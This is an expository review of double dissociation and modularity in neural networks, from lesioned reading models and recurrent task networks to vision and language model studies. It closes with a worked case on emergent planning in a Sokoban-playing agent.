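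The network passes every word through the same layers and has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, though a neuropsychologist might infer them. The difference comes from how the meanings are represented. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about a rose than about a role. Meanings with more features activate the clean-up units more strongly, so concrete words come to depend on the clean-up loop, which can recover them when the letter connections are damaged. Abstract words get less help from the loop and rely more on the direct route.

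Plaut and Shallice checked this explanation in the intact network. As expected, concrete words pushed the clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them near the middle. They had also expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning before clean-up, but found the opposite.

David Plaut analysed the model again in his 1995 paper *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. As Malharin and colleagues describe his results, damage to the letter connections mostly hurt abstract words and damage to the clean-up connections mostly hurt concrete ones, yet random damage in either place could produce either deficit. This is a worse problem for the method, because a neuropsychologist with one patient of each kind might infer two modules from a difference that is due to chance.

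### The reply from larger networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in the same year that such results don't carry over to large networks that spread their work over many units. They make the same case in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization* against the theorist Müller, who had cited neural networks as distributed systems that produce double dissociations. Bullinaria explains the evidence in a later chapter.

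Bullinaria and Chater trained networks on regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular items, which don't. Regular items help one another during training. In a reading model, practice on "dint" improves performance on "tint", while practice on "pint" worsens it. The network therefore learns regular items sooner and more securely, and loses them later when it is damaged. Bullinaria and Chater damaged their networks by removing random units or connections, shrinking all the weights, or adding noise to the weights. In large networks, each kind of damage produced the same single dissociation, with irregular items failing first.

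Small networks sometimes gave the opposite result. Bullinaria attributes this to individual units having too much influence. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all the contributions, because the others partly cancelled it. Removing that unit could shift the answer in either direction, so it acted almost as a module. With 100 hidden units this hardly ever happened. Bullinaria estimates that a network needs tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its dissociations are reliable.

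Plaut's network was also small, with only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer. But its size would be a poor explanation of the double dissociation, because the scores were averaged over 50 lesions, and Bullinaria doesn't argue that it was the cause. He says that he and Plaut disagree only about the word "module". Plaut's two lesions were in different places, which contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Researchers could call those places modules or not, and Bullinaria would rather they stopped using the term.

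This deals with the averages, but not with opposite deficits from damage in one place. Malharin and colleagues looked for such deficits in a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and damaged the copies at random. Damage to the letter connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies were worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more.

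Malharin and colleagues count any copy with a larger error on one kind of word, however small the difference, so part of this result may come from the bell curve that Juola and Plunkett describe. Their error measure, the distance between the output and the correct pattern, may also exaggerate the harm to concrete words, because a word with more features can have a larger error. If every feature disappears, the distance is √18 ≈ 4.2 for a word with 18 features and √5 ≈ 2.2 for a word with 5.

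Bullinaria himself later found an exception in a large network. He made irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones in training, which roughly cancelled the advantage of being regular. The network then lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavy damage. By choosing the right amounts of two kinds of damage, he got a full double dissociation in a network with no modules. This took careful balancing, but he points out that languages may already have that balance, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

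### What survives of the inference

A double dissociation therefore doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. Davies argues that it never did, and that researchers should treat it like other scientific evidence, as support for whichever explanation fits best. Separate modules are one possible explanation. The alternatives are chance, unequal amounts of damage, units that are individually too important, and backups for only one of the tasks, all specific enough to test in a network.

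Even if a researcher excludes all of those, a double dissociation supports only the fairly modest conclusion that some parts matter more to one task and other parts to the other. The tasks may still share nearly everything else. Chater compares this to allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, yet both foods go through the same digestive system, apart from a few late chemical steps.

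A double dissociation also doesn't show what a part does. The clean-up loop in the reading network could count as a module because it has a distinct job, sharpening meanings. But it isn't a module for concrete words, even though severe damage there hurts concrete words most. To learn what a part does, researchers need to vary the inputs and look at the mechanism, as Plaut and Shallice did when they compared how strongly each kind of word drove the loop.

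A single dissociation can also help rule out theories. When damaged, Bullinaria's models, which read every word by a single route, reproduce KT's trouble with irregular words but not WB's inability to read invented ones. WB's case is therefore evidence against single-route models of this kind, even without a second patient to pair it with.

### Cutting along directions instead of units

So far the candidate has been a set of units or connections. But a network could keep two tasks separate while using the same units for both, and then removing any unit would damage both tasks.

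Recurrent networks that learn many small laboratory tasks provide a test case. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) measured how much each unit's activity varies during one task compared with another:

(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

The score is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. The researchers found clusters of specialised units in networks with some activation functions but not in networks that use tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. They concluded that the tanh networks lacked this modular structure.

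Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of 256 units and 11 tasks. One pair of tasks was "Anti", in which the network has to point away from a stimulus, and "DM1", in which it has to point to the stronger of two stimuli. For this pair, 74% of units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5 with softplus, an activation function that never goes below zero, compared with 30% with tanh.

They then looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions in the units' joint activity. A matrix Q converts the activations h into new coordinates, z = Qh, and the researchers divide these into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. They allowed Q three degrees of freedom:

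- **A permutation** only reorders the units, so each block is still a set of whole units.
- **A rotation** turns the axes but keeps them at right angles. Suppose task A needs the number u and task B needs v, and the two units hold u + v and u − v. Removing either unit damages both tasks. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that carries only u and another that carries only v.
- **A linear map** can also stretch and slant the axes. If the units hold u + v and v, then u and v lie along directions 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can give each its own axis. Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers u.

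Every permutation in this scheme is also possible as a linear map, and so is every rotation, so the more freedom Q needs, the weaker the kind of modularity. To test a block, Saha and colleagues set it to zero at every time step, converted back to ordinary activations and let the network continue. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

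An intended drop is the accuracy a task loses when researchers remove its own block, and an unintended drop is the accuracy it loses when they remove the other task's block. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, so a good result from one lesion can't make up for a bad result from the other. In the table of invented scores, the intended drops are 50 and 45 points and the unintended drops are 5 and 10, so the index is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

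For Anti and DM1 in the tanh network, the index was 0.00 when Saha and colleagues removed the units with the most lopsided scores, and 0.08 when they searched for a better choice of units. It reached 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a linear map. In the softplus network, the index was already 0.59 with single units, and it reached 0.73 with a rotation.

These figures are better than they look on a scale that runs to 1. An answer counts as correct if it falls within the fifth of the circle centred on the target, so a network that points at random scores 20%. If each lesion reduced one task to guessing and left the other untouched, the index would be about 0.8.

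### Could the search create the separation?

Saha and colleagues trained Q to separate the tasks, so Q might have created the division it was supposed to find. The training goal offers some protection against this, because it rewarded Q when a simple readout could get the answer to Anti from one block and the answer to DM1 from the other. It didn't directly reward Q for finding blocks whose removal would damage performance. If the network had kept a copy of the same information elsewhere, removing a block would have done little harm, as with the single direction for motion.

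Saha and colleagues measured the index on 500 new trials per task, which guards against a Q that fits only the trials it trained on. But every 100 rounds, they estimated how much accuracy each task would lose without its block, and at the end they kept the version of Q with the highest estimate. They also tried several block sizes and limits on stretching, and 0.47 is the best result among them. Picking the best of several scores somewhat overstates the result, even when the scores come from new trials.

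In the softplus network, linear maps scored 0.70, slightly below the 0.73 for rotations. Every rotation is a linear map, so the search also missed some better linear maps. A more thorough search might therefore find more separation than these figures show.

The most convincing control uses other pairs of tasks in the same kind of network. One pairs DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, which needs everything DM1 needs as well as memory, and another pairs DM1 with a version that has extra stimuli to ignore. With linear maps and the most favourable settings, the index in the tanh network was 0.000 for the first pair and 0.002 for the second. If the method could create a division between any two tasks, it should have created one here. These results also count against a simpler explanation, that the blocks only hold the signal for which task to do, because these pairs have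 separate signals as well.

Two further controls come from the ten networks that judged motion or colour, where only linear maps had found a clear separation:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

Flexibility alone doesn't produce the effect. But these controls are easier to pass, because neither resembles a search that finds real information and divides it in a misleading way. A random map involves no search, and a map trained on shuffled answers comes from a search with no real information to find. Saha and colleagues also didn't run these controls on the 11-task networks that produced the 0.47.

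The controls make it likely that the tanh network keeps Anti and DM1 partly apart. Whether to call the two subspaces modules depends on what the word is for. Researchers can disrupt one task and largely spare the other, which meets the working definition. But this requires a calculated change to all the units at once, and ordinary damage to a group of units would hurt both tasks. Saha and colleagues also note that separate units would save wiring, because a later circuit would need connections only to the units it uses. A subspace spread over every unit doesn't save wiring in this way.

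Saha and colleagues report similar subspaces in vision models, for the content and style of pictures, and in language models, for grammar and meaning. The evidence for these is weaker than the paper's summary implies, because they only checked whether pictures or sentences close together in a subspace share the right property. This shows that the information is separable, but they didn't remove the subspaces and measure performance. As a next step, they suggest testing whether removing content would impair object recognition and spare judgements of texture.

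## What the tests find in vision and language models

Researchers control every picture a vision network sees, which makes removal experiments easier to interpret. Dobs and colleagues ran one on the network they had trained on faces and objects. They ranked its units by how much each task depended on them, switched off the highest-ranked units for one task, and tested the network on both. Switching off the top face units reduced accuracy much more on faces than on objects, and switching off the top object units did the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. They also found separation for other visual categories, to varying degrees.

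Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared this network with magnetic recordings from the brains of 22 people looking at 96 pictures of faces, ordinary objects and objects that look like faces. They calculated how different the brain's responses to each pair of pictures were, did the same for the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation peaked at 0.13 for the network trained on both tasks, 0.14 for one trained only on objects and 0.08 for one trained only on faces. Learning to tell people apart therefore didn't improve the overall match. In another test, though, only the network trained on both tasks relied, as people do, on face-like features such as eyes when it classified objects as faces.

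### Vision modules without category labels

The labels in the face experiment named individual people, which may have led the network to dedicate units to faces. Prince and colleagues removed this influence by training their network on 1.2 million unlabeled photographs. They looked for units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to any other kind of picture. In one late layer, 35.7% of units did so, compared with 14.6% in an untrained copy. The trained units showed the same selectivity on a second set of pictures, but the untrained ones did not.

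To measure recognition, the researchers froze the network and trained a final layer to name the 1,000 categories in ImageNet. The right name was among its five best guesses 61.5% of the time. The researchers then set each group of selective units to zero. ImageNet has no category for faces, but switching off the face units badly impaired recognition of several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear in photographs with people. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53 percentage points. When the researchers switched off the scene units instead, accuracy on the same ten categories rose by about 2 points.

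Picking the worst-hit categories and measuring the damage on the same images could exaggerate the differences between categories, so Prince and colleagues used half of the test images to pick the categories and the other half to measure the damage. Random lesions of the same size produced no meaningful differences between categories, so the dissociation depends on which units the researchers removed.

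The dissociation is better established than the names given to these groups of units. Switching off the "word" units made the model worse at recognizing insects, padlocks and wallets. ImageNet contains little writing, and the units may respond to thin lines, which letters and insect legs share. A test with pictures of words can show that a unit responds more strongly to words than to the other images tested, but not that its function is to read words.

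Prince and colleagues take a middle position between two theories of the visual brain. In modular theories, a few important categories have their own specialised areas, while in distributed theories, recognising anything depends on activity across the whole population of neurons. In their network, what a unit responds to depends on everything the layer has to tell apart, as in a distributed theory, but recognising any one category takes only a small share of the units. The final layer lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when about 85% of its weights were close to zero. The researchers had penalised that layer for using weights, so this result shows only that a small share of the connections is enough. The lesions are better evidence that particular units matter.

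They also found that the network's face-selective units predicted responses in a main face area of people's brains with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to identify people. The test used a broad mix of natural photographs, so the lower score doesn't mean the area has nothing to do with identity. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* reports that a network fitted only to recordings from the brain's face area identified faces better than networks fitted to other areas, and better than one trained on a task.

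The match between groups of units and brain areas also depends on the method of comparison. Prince and colleagues allowed each prediction to use only a few units, all with positive weights. With that restriction, face units nearly always predicted face areas best, and scene units did the same for scene areas. With ordinary regression, which allows negative weights, every group predicted every area reasonably well.

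### Grammar and reasoning

Research on language models started from the claim that a set of areas in the human brain, called the language network, responds to sentences, heard or read, but not to arithmetic, music or computer code. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models might need a similar division. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) summarises the argument and tests it.

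Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including word endings, sentence structure and the basic meanings of words. Functional competence is using language to do things, which takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The models of the time were fluent but often reasoned badly. The researchers proposed that models might reason better if different parts handled the two kinds of competence. Designers could build in that separation, or it could emerge in training.

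Reasoning in language models has improved greatly since then without designers having to build a separate module for grammar. This counts against the idea that models need a built-in division, but it leaves open whether training produced one. The brain evidence is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who question whether the form and use of language can be separated.

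In *The LLM language network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for language units with a test borrowed from neuroscience. They compared each unit's activation on sentences with its activation on lists of non-words, and selected the units with the greatest difference. These units predicted brain activity better than randomly chosen units did, and setting them to zero harmed the models' language. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi's team got mixed results when it extended the approach to reasoning.

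Hanna and colleagues think the language result could have another explanation. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences between sentences and non-words will tend to select them. Merely storing these units' values imprecisely makes models break down, so setting them to zero would damage language even if the units had no special connection with it. Comparison with random units can't rule this out, because a random sample contains few units with such large activations. A better control would remove units with equally large activations that do not distinguish sentences from non-words.

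### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, with tasks in four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. The eight language tasks cover grammar, word endings and word categories, and the twenty formal-reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code. The nine physical-reasoning tasks include predicting whether an object will float. The nine social-reasoning tasks involve judging what someone feels or believes, or whether an action is acceptable.

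The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights. Han and colleagues counted a task for a model only if the model answered both versions of a problem correctly at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. For each task, they used attribution patching to choose the top 0.1% of feed-forward units, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 2,000 units that share 460 have an overlap of 460/3,540, or 13%. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random lists of that size would share about two units, so even 3% is far above chance. Tasks in different domains evidently use some of the same units.

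Replacing the activations of one task's top units lowered performance by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. All six models showed this pattern, and averaging their separate results gives drops of 23.5 and 2.7 points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
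|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because its many tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average loss within domains from 25.9 points to 19, but the contrast with other domains remains large.

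The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Replacing its units lowered performance on other social tasks by 7.9 points, while replacing units from other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7. Neither comparison of within-domain and cross-domain damage was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The overlap in units was significant, so there is some evidence of a social grouping, but not firm evidence that its units do a separate job.

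The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the units' activations. The activations that Han and colleagues put in come from a problem with a different right answer, so they push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information. When the researchers repeated the test in one model with each unit's average activation, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within language from 19.6 to 6.2. Losses in other domains stayed below one point, so the losses were still selective. But the model kept most of its performance without any problem-specific information from these units, which suggests that they are influential parts of a larger mechanism.

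Han and colleagues illustrate this selectivity in ordinary text by asking a model to compare two rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. When they set the model's language units to zero, it gave a mostly sound physical explanation in faulty grammar. It wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics when they did the same to its physical-reasoning units. For this demonstration they removed the top 5% of units, a much larger lesion than in the main experiment.

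### Could the tasks have created the groups?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the units might be responding to vocabulary. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks by the similarity of their prompts and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best measure of prompt similarity, which represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, while grouping by shared units scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain also shared more units than tasks in different domains after a regression controlled for prompt similarity. This effect was smallest when the control was sentence meaning, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures.

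Format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a question. Units that compare a new case with earlier examples would help with all seven, whatever the subject. The sentence measure captures some of this resemblance, but a more direct control would put physical and social questions in the same range of formats.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language problems but 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its important units separated language from everything else but did not clearly divide the three kinds of reasoning. The datasets alone therefore don't produce the full pattern.

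The comparison with GPT-2 is less decisive about word meaning. If GPT-2's output barely changes between two versions of a problem, attribution patching has little effect to trace to particular units, even if the model has units for physical or social topics. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in many ways besides reasoning ability, and it isn't an untrained control. Running the large models with random weights would help, especially since Li and Li found that closely related grammar tasks shared some important units even before training.

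Which brain network each task belongs to is also partly a hypothesis. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. For example, they placed a moral judgement task in the social domain because of what the brain's social network generally does.

### Hanna and colleagues' circuits

Hanna and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether language models handle grammar separately from other uses of language. They tested five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. Their five formal tasks, called grammar tasks here, cover verb agreement, pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, plurals of invented words, and categories such as roses being flowers. The other tasks include tracking which object is in which box, comparing years, and recalling a country's capital.

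For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task while the rest of the model receives activations from an altered prompt. They measured its faithfulness:

F = (circuit's score − altered model's score) / (intact model's score − altered model's score)

Suppose the score is the probability of "are" minus that of "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". The intact model scores 0.8, and with every activation taken from "The key on the cabinet" it scores −0.8. A circuit that scores 0.6 recovers 1.4 of the 1.6 points between those scores, so its faithfulness is 0.875. Hanna and colleagues kept adding connections until faithfulness reached at least 0.85, so each circuit recovers most of the model's performance.

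They calculated the overlap between circuits as in the study of 46 tasks. They also ran one task with only the circuit for another and measured how much of the intact model's performance that circuit recovered.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of circuits | Median recovery with the other task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Two grammar tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two other tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

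The grammar tasks hardly formed a group when their circuits were compared by overlap. Automatic grouping put some grammar tasks with a year-comparison task and another with object-tracking tasks. The small overlap between grammar and other tasks doesn't seem to come from reading English, because symbolic arithmetic and repeating random tokens overlapped with the grammar tasks by a similar amount. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers, which may do general work for any task.

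All five grammar tasks did group together, apart from the rest, when the researchers swapped circuits between tasks. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single numbers instead of connections. But a typical grammar circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another grammar task, so it is far from a general grammar module.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 1,000 connections each and share 200 of them. Their overlap is 200/1,800, or 11%. Each circuit may still do the other's task fairly well if those 200 carry most of the important information, but swapping will fail if they are minor. Swapping is therefore the more informative test of whether two tasks use the same mechanism, although it can miss shared connections that work against the right answer.

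### Why the studies differ

Han and colleagues found that tasks grouped strongly by overlap, while Hanna and colleagues found almost no such grouping. The choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference. Nine of Han and colleagues' formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and several of these use the same sums in digits and in words. Three of their eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Such near-duplicates should share units. Hanna and colleagues chose fewer, more varied tasks, but also found high overlap between similar ones. The highest overlap of any pair, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital.

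The cutoff matters at least as much. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with longer lists of units:

| Units kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

In Hanna and colleagues' results, the median overlap between two grammar circuits is also about 1.4 times the median between a grammar circuit and a non-grammar circuit. The studies count different things, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, a circuit that has to recover 85% of performance needs many supporting parts, and tasks tend to share those parts. The ratio must fall somewhat as circuits grow, because any two circuits overlap more as they approach the size of the whole model.

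Removing units shows the same decline. In one model, replacing the top 0.1% of units lowered scores by 18 points within domains and 2 points across them, with each domain counting equally. Replacing the top 5% lowered them by 43 and 17 points. The specialised units are a small core inside a mechanism that other tasks also use, so a researcher could describe the same model as having fairly separate domains or heavily shared ones, depending on how many units count as part of a domain.

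The studies also divided the models into different kinds of parts. In their main analysis, Hanna and colleagues treated a whole feed-forward layer as a single component. Han and colleagues found that units for different domains sit mostly in the same middle and late layers, so an analysis by layer would miss much of the separation. Hanna and colleagues also ran a finer analysis and again found little overlap between any tasks, but they counted the numbers in a component's output as "neurons", whereas Han and colleagues studied the units inside the feed-forward layers. Tasks that share every unit can still use separate subspaces, but neither study looked for these.

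Model size may add to the difference, since Han and colleagues' smallest model is about three times as large as Hanna and colleagues' largest. To find out what causes the difference, researchers could run both methods on the same models and tasks, at several cutoffs.

The studies disagree about overlap, but together they give fairly good evidence that grammar and reasoning depend partly on different mechanisms. In the large models, damaging language units had almost no effect on reasoning. In the smaller ones, grammar circuits were nearly useless for other tasks, and vice versa. There is less evidence that all grammar tasks share one module. The finer division between kinds of reasoning rests mainly on Han and colleagues' results and is least certain for the social domain.

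### From brains to a general principle

Han and colleagues conclude that a division of labour found in both brains and language models may be "a fundamental property of intelligent systems", because the two come from very different processes. Biologists reason similarly when bats and dolphins both evolve echolocation, inferring that it is a good solution to a problem they share. Nancy Kanwisher drew a similar lesson from the face network, telling Michalowski that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

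The part of this argument about energy is convincing. Neurons use a lot of energy, and neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise to keep most of them quiet. Language models form specialised units even though nothing in their training penalises having many active units. Saving energy is therefore not necessary for specialisation, although it may still contribute in brains. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate units stop different computations from interfering with one another.

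The comparison with evolution has a weakness. Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, but language models learn from text that human brains produced. People already sort that text by subject, with arithmetic in worksheets, code in repositories, and feelings and motives in novels. A model could acquire a human-like division from these patterns, rather than arriving at it independently because it is a good way to organise a mind.

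The division may still be useful to the model. Arithmetic and social reasoning may need different calculations no matter who writes about them, and people may sort the text by subject partly for that reason. But the resemblance is consistent with either explanation. To test them, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text that mixes the domains to different degrees and see whether the boundaries move. They could also train models on data that people did not produce.

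The vision results are somewhat more independent because Prince and colleagues trained their network on pictures without labels, although people still took the photographs and chose which ones went into ImageNet. The network developed few units for bodies, although the human brain has large areas for them. They suspect that the photographs contained too little variety in poses and social interactions. If so, the modules that form depend heavily on what a system has to tell apart, and human-like modules are most likely where its experience resembles ours.

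The six language models also provide few independent cases, because all are transformers trained on similar text. Han and colleagues chose the four domains from research on the brain and set the clustering method to produce four groups. The close match between the groups and the domains is still informative, because the method could have grouped the tasks differently. But another set of tasks might reveal equally strong divisions with no counterpart in the brain.

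Even many independent cases would show only that intelligent systems tend to develop modules, not that they need them. To test whether modules are necessary, researchers would have to prevent them from forming while a model trains, without otherwise making learning harder, and then check whether the model could still learn to reason equally well.

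## A worked case: planning learned without a built-in planner

A network of about 1.3 million weights that plays only the puzzle game Sokoban appears to plan its moves, although nobody built a planner into it. Researchers have got much further in tracing this ability from behaviour down to individual weights than they have with abilities in large language models, which are hard to trace because the models do so many jobs at once.

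A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. Greedy play often fails because the push that looks best now may block another box's path.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on the game with model-free reinforcement learning. An agent gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and pays a small cost for every step. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, v, of the reward still to come. Training then changes the weights in the direction

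(g − v) × ∇ log π(a)

where g is the reward that followed, a is the move the agent made, and π(a) is the probability the network had given to that move. Moves that turn out better than expected become more likely, and disappointing ones become less likely. "Model-free" means that nobody supplies a model of how the board changes after a move, or trains the network to predict it.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has no built-in routine for trying out moves. Each of its three layers keeps its memory in 32 grids, or channels, laid out like the board with one number per square. Convolutional filters update every square from its neighbourhood. The network runs through its layers three times before each move (each run is a "tick") and carries its memory over to the next move.

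### MuZero's built-in planner

DeepMind's MuZero does have such a routine. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions and a hand-written search that uses them:

1. A representation function turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
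3. A prediction function estimates which moves are promising in a hidden state and how well the game will go from there.
4. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero also used, calls these functions over and over to simulate possible futures, and favours the move it has explored most.

MuZero runs 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Its hidden states don't have to resemble the board, as long as they lead to good predictions. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) combined DRC with built-in planning by using a DRC network as the dynamics function in a Sokoban agent.

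### What extra time does

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion training steps, their agent, DRC, solved 99% of new levels. An agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model solved 84%, and two networks whose architecture imitates a planning algorithm solved 56% and 57%. DRC trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. But a large feed-forward network with no memory solved 96% of the standard levels, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

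A more specific sign of planning is that an agent does better with more time to compute before it acts. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while the board stayed the same. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network with an ordinary, non-convolutional memory did not improve when made to wait.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found a gain of 4.7% from six waiting steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, even though every step reduces its score. Six waiting steps removed about 75% of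 these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a waiting move that had a smaller penalty than walking, it replaced many of the circles with waits. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute.

A network that doesn't plan could also benefit from waiting, so behaviour alone can't show whether DRC plans. DRC's filters mostly pass information from one square to the next, so even a simple rule might work better once information about a distant wall has arrived.

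### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They expected a Sokoban plan to specify, for each square, the direction (if any) from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which the agent will next push a box off it.

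The researchers trained linear probes to read these facts from the network's memory. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. As a check, they trained similar probes on the raw board, which did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to each probe's input helped the raw-board probes a lot but the network probes very little, so the network evidently stores its expectations about a square at that square.

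The raw-board comparison is less strict than it sounds because its probes received only one or nine squares as input, while the network's memory at each square can already combine information from the whole board. A network with random weights would be a better control because it would also combine information across squares.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and several grew at once. During five waiting steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. In some levels the network first formed a direct route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. Of their three conditions, this one has the weakest support,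 because the evidence consists of examples they chose and interpreted.

### Changing the plan

Probes can read information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They wrote a new answer into a square by adding the probe's weights for that answer to the activations there. They wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

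| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The contrast is clearest for edits to box routes in the last layer. Random edits to the agent's route succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some random vectors must have worked often. This may be because almost any disturbance along the short route can push the agent onto the only alternative.

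The near-perfect figure for agent routes also depends on the specially designed levels. In ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% if success in any of the three other directions counted. The corresponding figures for the agent's direction were only 7% and 21%. Both studies suggest that a plan influences behaviour, but the evidence is stronger for the boxes' routes than for the agent's.

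Bush and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the network, saved every million steps early in training. The more accurately the probes decoded a version's plans, the more extra levels that version solved when given five steps to wait. Part of this correlation could arise because an agent that has barely trained moves erratically, which makes its future moves hard to predict from anything. The timing fits the idea that the plans produce the benefit from waiting, but the evidence that the plans matter comes from the edits.

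### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to explain much of the planning in terms of the network's weights. They found that they could read the plan directly from certain channels, without a probe. If a box has to move down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two. The researchers call these path channels. The network builds the plan in stages, which overlap in time:

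1. **Starting.** Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels in the squares around them.
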